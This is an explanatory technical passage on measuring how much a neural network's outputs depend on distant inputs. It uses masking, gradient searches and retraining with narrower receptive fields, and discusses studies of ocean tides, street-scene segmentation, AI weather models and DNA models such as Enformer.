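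A search finds the influence a patch can have within the size limit, which may be very different from its influence on ordinary inputs. Suppose the weights connecting a patch to a distant output alternate between +0.00001 and −0.00001 like the squares of a checkerboard. In a smooth temperature field, neighbouring values are nearly equal, so their effects nearly cancel. The search would find a checkerboard of high and low temperatures, which produces a clear distant response but never occurs in the data. To measure ordinary use, the tester should compare the effect of the searched change with the effect of substituting patches from other samples. If only the searched change has a distant effect, the network can respond at that distance but probably doesn't on ordinary inputs.

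An unsuccessful search is better evidence that the output doesn't depend on the distant input than one blank difference image, because the search tries many changes. It still isn't proof, since saturation can leave the search with no gradient to follow, and the search may stop at a local optimum.

### When a distant response doesn't help

As the earlier temperature example showed, even a clear distant difference doesn't prove that the network needs the distant input. The change may make some predictions better and others worse, or be too small to matter. Let e be the original error, meaning the true value minus the original output. After masking, the error becomes e + D, so the average squared error changes by

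average of D² + 2 × average of (D × e)

If D is unrelated to the original error, the second term is zero. Suppose D is typically 0.01, a hundred times a noise floor of 0.0001, and the original average squared error is 1. Masking then raises the error by only 0.01%, from 1 to 1.0001, even though the response is unmistakable.

Masking can improve the output. Suppose the true value is 3.0, but an irrelevant distant region raises the network's output from 3.0 to 3.1. Masking that region restores the correct value. Here D is 0.1 and e is −0.1, so the squared error changes by 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01.

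If masking makes the predictions worse, the fill might be responsible. The network may also have learned to use distant input when nearer input would have worked as well. Training new networks that never have access to the distant input is a stronger test of whether the task needs it.

### Retraining with less context

The tester can restrict the network's receptive field or crop the input around each output. Both methods let the network learn to make the best use of the remaining input. Cropping prevents the distant input from affecting the output by any route, including normalization and attention, but it brings the border closer to the output and requires a separate crop for each output or small group of outputs. Restricting the receptive field lets the network process the whole grid at once, but the tester has to check that no global operation still passes distant information to the output.

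The networks being compared should have about the same number of parameters. Otherwise the one with the wider view might do better because it has more weights. Replacing a 3 by 3 kernel with a 5 by 5 kernel widens the view but raises the number of weights per pair of channels from 9 to 25. A dilated 3 by 3 kernel widens the view while keeping the number at 9.

The tester should use the same training data and procedure for every network, and train each version several times from different random starting weights. Four widths with five runs each would require 20 training runs. Sarpong and Commey describe retraining-based tests of attribution methods as very computationally demanding, and this many runs may be infeasible for a large weather model. For a small U-Net, the computation required can be modest.

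### The internal-tide study

In *Disentangling Internal Tides from Balanced Motions with Deep Learning*, Wang, Uncu and colleagues (2025) estimated a network's reach from gradients and then trained networks with narrower views. Internal tides are waves beneath the ocean surface that form when tidal currents flow over underwater ridges and slopes. They slightly raise and lower the sea surface, but currents and eddies affect its height much more and also scatter the waves. The network, a U-Net, receives a map of sea surface height and is trained to return the part caused by internal tides.

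The data came from simulations of a turbulent ocean jet on a grid with points 4 km apart. Wang and colleagues trained the U-Net on 600 snapshots from four simulations and tested it on 150 from a fifth, which was more turbulent than the others. The comparison below covers the region around the jet, where strong scattering makes the tide hardest to recover.

The main U-Net shrinks and enlarges the grid four times, which gives it a theoretical receptive field about 200 points, or 800 km, wide. That is similar to the width of the jet's bends. To estimate how much of this field the trained network used, Wang and colleagues computed gradient maps for evenly spaced output positions and averaged their absolute values over 30 test snapshots. The radius around each output that contained 95% of the total gradient averaged 78 points, or 312 km.

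Wang and colleagues also trained two shallower U-Nets that shrink the grid only twice. The first has a receptive field of 44 points, or 176 km. In the second, the two 3 by 3 convolutions at the coarsest level have dilation rates of 2 and 3. One cell at that level spans four input points, so the dilation adds 8 and 16 points to the width, giving a receptive field of 68 points, or 272 km. Extra channels give each shallow network 4.5% more parameters than the main one. They trained each shallow network five times and found little variation between the results.

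| Network | Width of theoretical receptive field | Distance in each direction | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main U-Net | 800 km | 400 km | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Shallow, with dilation | 272 km | 136 km | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Shallow, without dilation | 176 km | 88 km | 0.39 | 0.64 |

An R² of 0 would mean a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average. The main network's gradients reached 312 km from the output, but a network limited to input within about 136 km in each direction (about 192 km at the corners of its square receptive field) had an R² only 0.02 lower. The gradient radius would therefore have been a poor guide to how much context the task needed.

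One reason is that many weak gradients can add up over a large area. A circle with a radius of 78 points contains about 19,100 points, and roughly three-quarters of them lie outside the 68 by 68 square that the dilated network uses. Taking absolute values also counts positive and negative gradients that would cancel on a smooth field. The distant sea surface may also repeat information available nearby. Wang and colleagues call their gradient measure heuristic because it describes only the response to tiny changes.

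In the paper, the two shallow networks are the clean comparison because they have the same depth and almost the same number of parameters. Widening the receptive field from 176 to 272 km raised R² by 0.05, so distance still mattered. The remaining gap of 0.02 to the main network is harder to interpret. The main network is also deeper, so some or all of that gap could come from its depth rather than from the input beyond 136 km.

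The study's test data came from a single simulation, so the small variation between retrained networks doesn't measure how the results would vary in other conditions. Wang and colleagues also couldn't test a more local network with as many parameters, because it would have needed too much memory.

The comparison also covers only networks whose sole input is sea surface height. Adding surface velocity and temperature raised the main network's R² near the jet from 0.46 to 0.92, a far larger gain than any from a wider view. A network with those inputs might need a different amount of context. The necessary width also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues cite work on a different turbulence problem in which a receptive field of only 9 by 9 points gave the best results.

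Training the main U-Net took about 25 minutes on one GPU, so a tester with a network of similar size could try several widths and random starts within a day.

### What retraining can't show about the original network

A retrained network may solve the task differently. If a narrow network does as well as the original, the distant input isn't necessary for that level of accuracy, but the original may still depend on it. In Tian's genetic experiment, deleting layers from the trained network reduced accuracy far more than training a new network without them did.

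A network can depend on distant data even when the task doesn't require it, which matters if that data is unreliable. Suppose a wide forecasting network uses a distant sensor, and a narrow network trained without it is just as accurate. If the sensor fails, the wide network's forecasts may become much worse, while the narrow network's stay the same. The narrow network's accuracy shows that a safer network is possible, but not how the wide network already in use would perform without the sensor. To test that, the tester has to mask the sensor's readings and measure the change in the wide network's error over many inputs.

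If the narrow network does worse, it may lack information or, as Kong pointed out, may have trained badly. Testing several widths helps, because a steady improvement as the view widens is harder to attribute to one bad training run. Such an improvement still doesn't show that the original network uses the distant information in the same way as the new ones. Krell and colleagues' results suggest that even networks with the same design and similar accuracy can rely on different parts of a correlated input.

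An average score can also hide cases where distant input is essential. If removing it multiplies the error by ten on 1% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, the average error rises by only 9%. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues blurred some of their input fields, the average scores barely changed, although the network became much worse at reproducing fine detail. The tester should therefore compare the wide and narrow networks separately for different regions, weather conditions and sizes of feature, especially where there is a physical reason to expect a distant influence.

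## Three published tests of distant dependence

A tester needs a standard to judge whether a network's reach is right or wrong, and studies of street photographs, weather and DNA have each used a different one. The street study found dependence that shouldn't exist, the weather study found reach that looked physically sensible, and the DNA study found that a network made little use of the distant input it was built to include.

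### Cars and sidewalks

Shetty and colleagues tested how much UperNet, a network that labels every pixel, relies on other objects in the scene. They used ADE20k, a large set of labelled photographs, and removed one object at a time from each photograph. They cut out the object's labelled outline, slightly widened, and a second network inpainted the gap with background. They removed only objects covering less than 30% of the image, because the second network inpainted larger gaps poorly. They then compared UperNet's labels for the rest of the image before and after the removal.

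Their score was intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true sidewalk covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 900 pixels as sidewalk, 800 of them correctly. Together the regions cover 1,100 pixels, so the score is 800/1,100, or 0.73. If the network also labels 400 pixels of road as sidewalk after the car is removed, the combined area grows to 1,500 pixels and the score falls to 0.53.

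Shetty and colleagues counted a class as affected if its score changed by at least a threshold α. Removing the cars affected the road in 21% of photographs that contained both cars and road, and the sidewalk in 22% of photographs that contained both cars and sidewalk.

These percentages depend on α, and the paper doesn't give its value. The change of 0.19 in the example would count if α were 0.1 but not if it were 0.2. The score is also more sensitive for small regions. Wrongly adding 50 pixels to a perfectly labelled 100-pixel sidewalk lowers its score from 1 to 0.67, but the same mistake on a 10,000-pixel road lowers it only to 0.995. The threshold α applies to improvements as well as declines. Most of the average changes were for the worse, but removing an armchair improved the labels of other chairs and sofas.

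The network might have been reacting to traces of the inpainting. Shetty and colleagues argue that it wasn't, because removing a given class of object strongly affected a few specific classes and left most others unchanged. Traces of inpainting should have disturbed the labels whatever the object was. This rules out a general reaction to inpainting, but not one specific to cars. A car often hides part of the boundary between road and sidewalk, so the inpainting network has to generate the part of the boundary that UperNet is supposed to detect.

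A control in the paper's appendix tests this more directly. Shetty and colleagues flipped the car's mask left to right and inpainted the mirrored area, leaving the car in place. UperNet's labels barely changed, whereas removing the car changed them clearly. However, the paper shows this only for example photographs, and the mirrored area may have been easier to inpaint. Calculating the percentage of photographs affected by mirrored masks and comparing it with the 21% and 22% would settle the question.

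They then retrained UperNet on a mixture of original and edited photographs. In the best version, they more often removed objects that the network already labelled well, and penalized it for still predicting an object after its removal. Removing even the most disruptive class of object now affected the labelling of the road in only 9% of cases and the sidewalk in 14%. Average intersection over union across all classes rose slightly, from 0.377 to 0.385.

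Retraining on inpainted images might simply have taught the network to ignore inpainting. Unedited photographs are therefore better evidence, and Shetty and colleagues compared 258 that contained cars with 149 that didn't:

| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Retrained | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

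Retraining narrowed the drop on sidewalks from 0.27 to 0.19, mainly by improving the labels on streets without cars. This supports the conclusion that the original network depended on cars, and suggests that retraining reduced the dependence without removing it. Missing cars may not explain the whole original drop, though, because streets without cars may be harder to label for other reasons.

Shetty and colleagues didn't use an effect's size to decide whether it was a fault. Removing a plant affected the label of its pot in 50% of cases, more than twice the figure for cars and roads. They called this reasonable, because a pot without a plant looks like a trash can. They objected to the dependence on cars because it could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

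The study also doesn't measure how far the effect of removing an object extends. Its score combines all the pixels of a class, whether they touch the removed object or lie on the other side of the image. The paper includes examples in which removing a small object changed labels far away, but gives no distances. A distance profile would show how much of the 21% and 22% came from distant pixels.

### Disturbing a weather model

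Hakim and Masanam asked whether Pangu-Weather, a transformer that forecasts global weather, had learned how disturbances travel or only patterns that keep the forecast error low. They expected a local change to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevented it.

They added disturbances instead of masking anything. Each experiment started from the average weather of a season, written x̄, plus a local disturbance x′. In three of the four experiments, x′ was part of the starting state and faded smoothly to zero at a set distance, such as 2,000 km. A forecast from average weather drifts away from it, so they subtracted that drift at every step. The disturbance then evolves as

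x′ after one step = N(x̄ + x′) − N(x̄)

where N is the network. For a single step, this is a difference image with the sign reversed, because it subtracts the undisturbed output from the disturbed one. At later steps, the response goes back into the network while the background stays fixed.

Adding a disturbance let them choose changes whose effects meteorologists already understand. The disturbance's smooth edges also avoided the sharp boundary of an ordinary mask. But average weather is smoother than any single day in the training data, so the network was working on unfamiliar input.

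In one experiment, a trough of low pressure placed high over the western Pacific reached the central Pacific after two days. By day four the disturbance had spread to western North America, with storms forming at the surface along the way. In another experiment, heating part of the tropics by 0.1 K per day produced a small, mostly local response after five days. By day 20 the response had grown into a chain of waves extending far outside the tropics.

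The most demanding experiment lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by up to 100 m and left every other variable unchanged. Air should first flow towards the low and then turn because of the Earth's rotation, until it blows around the low. Pangu-Weather reproduced this sequence. The added wind reached about 5 m/s after one hour and 10 m/s after three, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the height contours.

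In the hurricane experiment, low-pressure systems weaker than about 5 hPa didn't intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. A test that used only a weak disturbance would have missed the effect.

Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model encodes realistic physics. Their evidence is mostly visual, and they didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The maps of the Pacific trough have contours only every 20 m, so a weak global response wouldn't appear on them.

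### Physical speed limits

The speed of sound gives a rough upper limit on how far a pressure change can travel through the air in one forecast step. Slower waves give tighter limits:

| Speed | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 m/s (sound) | 1,200 km | 7,300 km | 29,000 km |
| 50 m/s (fastest wave important for weather) | 180 km | 1,080 km | 4,300 km |
| 20 m/s (main signal along the equator in Pangu-Weather) | 72 km | 430 km | 1,700 km |

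Sound takes about 16 hours to travel 20,000 km, which is roughly the greatest distance between any two places on Earth. A global response within a 24-hour step would therefore break no physical limit, but a response 5,000 km away after one hour would.

Pangu-Weather has separate versions for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and whether an experiment can test the speed-of-sound limit depends on which version it uses. The pressure experiment could test it because it used the shorter steps, but the maps of the Pacific trough begin on day two, which is too late. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the pressure experiment on the equator, signals moved both east and west at about 20 m/s, typical of tropical gravity waves, with a weaker signal at the speed of sound.

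The wave speed of 50 m/s comes from *Learning to Advect* (2026), which describes a forecasting network that moves information along winds it estimates internally. For a six-hour step, that network should use input from a circle with a radius of 1,080 km, shifted by the local wind. On Pangu-Weather's grid, where a cell is about 28 km wide at the equator, that radius is about 39 cells, compared with about 264 at the speed of sound.

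A network can exceed these limits and still forecast well. If the starting data for one region are poor, distant values may help estimate the conditions there, and a network trained to minimize error may learn to use them. Its response to a distant change would then reduce error on average, even though no physical wave could produce it. Exceeding the limit therefore shows only that the network isn't simply simulating how disturbances spread.

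Wind speed can also show that a network's receptive field is too small. *Physical Scales Matter* (2025) compares the receptive field of a network that forecasts thunderstorms with the distance the wind carries a storm. It argues that giving the network a simple forecast of storms drifting with the wind should help only when that distance is about as large as the receptive field. For a two-hour forecast, this requires a wind of about 30 m/s, which carries a storm 216 km. But a centred receptive field extends only half its width upwind, so some storms could come from outside it at about 15 m/s.

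### Later tests of weather models

Later tests have mostly been less favourable, and several found that responses did not spread far enough. In his June 2025 slides, *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Hakim described Pangu-Weather's equatorial response as too localized, with no long waves. He also pointed out jumps in the response every three hours, the largest at 24 hours. The 2023 paper had traced these to switches between the model's versions.

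*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, 2024) compares two machine-learning models, SFNO and GraphCast, directly with a physics-based model, which Hakim and Masanam had not done. The researchers used a single pressure reading from the North Pacific to adjust the starting states of 80 forecasts, and compared the average six hours later with that of 80 unadjusted forecasts. In the physics-based model, a gravity wave spread outward from the site of the reading. SFNO produced only a weak wave, and GraphCast produced none. The rest of the horizontal pattern near the site was similar in all three models, so a tester who looked only at the strongest part of the response would have missed the fault.

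A later master's thesis, *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), repeated and extended the original experiments on several AI models. All the models appeared to move towards the expected balance between wind and pressure. But in the experiments on wave growth, most produced at least one physically unrealistic feature.

In June 2025, a workshop group repeated the Pacific experiment on Pangu-Weather and SFNO. Its preliminary notes, *ml group*, describe instabilities growing outside the disturbed region in both models. These could be a real distant response or growing rounding errors, and a run with no disturbance would help distinguish them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* reports such a control for Pangu-Weather. With single-precision arithmetic and the same type of GPU throughout, a zero disturbance produced zero difference. Small disturbances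 grew noticeably more with a less precise number format. Selz and Craig (2026) found in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect* that numerical noise alone caused the rapid early growth of small differences in some AI models.

*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added patches of swell to an otherwise calm ocean. Theory predicts how swell should travel across such a simple background, so the researchers knew what to expect without a second model.

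Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) included observations in their comparison. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, they gave NeuralGCM the sea surface temperatures of past years and examined its response to El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes weather in distant regions. The model reproduced the main distant patterns, but with errors in the chain of waves that connects them to the Pacific.

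Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, did roughly the reverse of masking. They ran FourCastNet V2, Aurora, Prithvi WxC and GraphCast for 30 days, by which time the forecasts no longer matched the real weather. Every six hours after that, they replaced the forecast temperatures over land with values from ERA5 or MERRA-2, two reconstructions of past weather. They measured how much this improved the temperature forecast over the ocean at different distances from land.

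Within 100 km of land, the improvement ranged from 2.3% for Prithvi WxC to 62.0% for Aurora. Farther out it shrank towards zero, and for three of the four models it became negative, meaning that correcting the land made their forecasts over the distant ocean worse. Diggikar and colleagues suggest that the mismatch at the edge of the corrected region may have spread outward, much as effects from the edge of a mask can. They ran each experiment once, from a single starting date. They measured the improvement between days 41 and 60, so the results don't show how far influence spreads in a single step.

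### Distant enhancers in DNA

Unlike UperNet, networks that read DNA are meant to use distant input. A DNA sequence is a one-dimensional grid of letters. A gene's promoter is next to the point where a cell starts copying the gene into RNA, and it controls the copying. Enhancers are other stretches of DNA that can increase the copying, sometimes from tens of thousands of letters away. A network that predicts a gene's activity should therefore respond to both.

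Enformer, a transformer with about 250 million parameters, takes 196,000 letters as input, so it can use DNA up to 98,000 letters on each side of a gene's starting point. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, the 2021 paper that introduced it, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured activity, up from 0.81 for earlier models. The paper attributes the improvement to the wider receptive field and better flow of information between distant positions, and says that the model attends to enhancers.

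In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) tested how much distant sequence contributes to Enformer's predictions. They kept a window of DNA centred on each gene's starting point and replaced everything outside it with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. They then compared the predictions with measured activity in human tissues, using genes that Enformer hadn't seen in training. Because small shifts of the input can change the output, they averaged each prediction over six runs covering both DNA strands and several small offsets.

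With a window of 1,001 letters, about 0.5% of the input, Enformer explained about two-thirds as much of the variation in gene activity as with the full sequence. Widening the window to about 40,000 letters helped substantially. The outermost two-thirds of the input, more than about 30,000 letters from the gene, added only about 1% of the total.

The fill is unlikely to explain why masking the distant two-thirds hardly affected accuracy. Long stretches of N could disturb the network, but this would normally worsen its predictions and so make the distant sequence seem more important than it is. With the 1,001-letter window, which leaves 99.5% of the input masked, the fill could account for some of the lost accuracy.

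The wider input also doesn't seem to be the main reason for Enformer's improvement over its predecessor, Basenji2, which uses about 40,000 letters. When Karollus and colleagues limited Enformer to about the same amount, it still predicted substantially better than Basenji2, which suggests that other parts of its design or training matter more.

Enformer's low use of distant DNA would be correct if distant DNA rarely affected gene activity. To check this, Karollus and colleagues looked at where known regulatory elements lie. Most are close to their genes, which partly justifies Enformer's focus on nearby DNA. But the outer two-thirds of the input contains about 25% of the enhancers that laboratory experiments have confirmed, and about 20% of the known genetic variants linked to differences in gene activity.

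These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 1%, because they are shares of elements, while the 1% measures explained variation. If distant enhancers are mostly weak, a quarter of them could account for much less than a quarter of the variation. A few genes could also depend heavily on a distant enhancer without changing the average much, and nearby DNA could substitute for some of the masked sequence.

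Experiments that switch off individual enhancers in living cells provide a more direct comparison. Karollus and colleagues simulated such experiments by changing the same stretches of DNA in the networks' input. The networks failed to capture the effects of enhancers, particularly at medium and long distances and for highly active genes, and they generally predicted small effects for distant elements. The networks therefore responded too weakly to the enhancers themselves, a fault that average accuracy couldn't have shown.

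Karollus and colleagues think the cause is probably the training data. Sequences that look like enhancers are about equally common at every distance within 100,000 letters of a gene, but confirmed enhancers become much rarer with distance. Suppose half of the enhancer-like sequences near a gene affect it, but only one in 50 of the distant ones does. A network that treated every distant one as active would be wrong 49 times out of 50, so it could lower its error by learning to ignore them all. A wider receptive field wouldn't correct this, and Karollus and colleagues expect the solution to require much more data, including new kinds.

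*In silico prediction of variant effects*, a 2025 review for plant breeders, still cites this result as a limitation of Enformer. Newer models accept much longer sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, takes about a million letters. Researchers can use the same two tests to check whether such a model uses the extra length. They can shrink the window and measure the accuracy, then change confirmed enhancers and compare the predicted effects with the measured ones.

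### What counts as the right amount of reach

| Study | Standard | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | labels should stay the same when an unrelated object disappears | unwanted dependence | someone has to decide which objects are unrelated |
| Weather | known wave patterns and speeds | reach that is too long or too short | upper limits become useless over long steps |
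| DNA | measured gene activity and confirmed enhancers | missing dependence | experiments can miss weak enhancers |

A test that only sets an upper limit on how far influence can reach is easy to pass. A network that labelled each pixel from its immediate surroundings would pass the street-scene test almost perfectly, however poor its labels were. A weather model in which disturbances never moved would also stay within the speed-of-sound limit. GraphCast's missing gravity wave could be detected only because the physics-based model showed that a wave should have been there.

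A standard that only requires a distant response has the opposite weakness, because it would pass a DNA network that responded to every enhancer-like sequence, including many that have no effect. Karollus and colleagues' data also include sequences whose effect on a gene was tested but not confirmed. A tester can mask these and the confirmed enhancers at the same distance from their genes and check whether the network responds more strongly to the confirmed enhancers.
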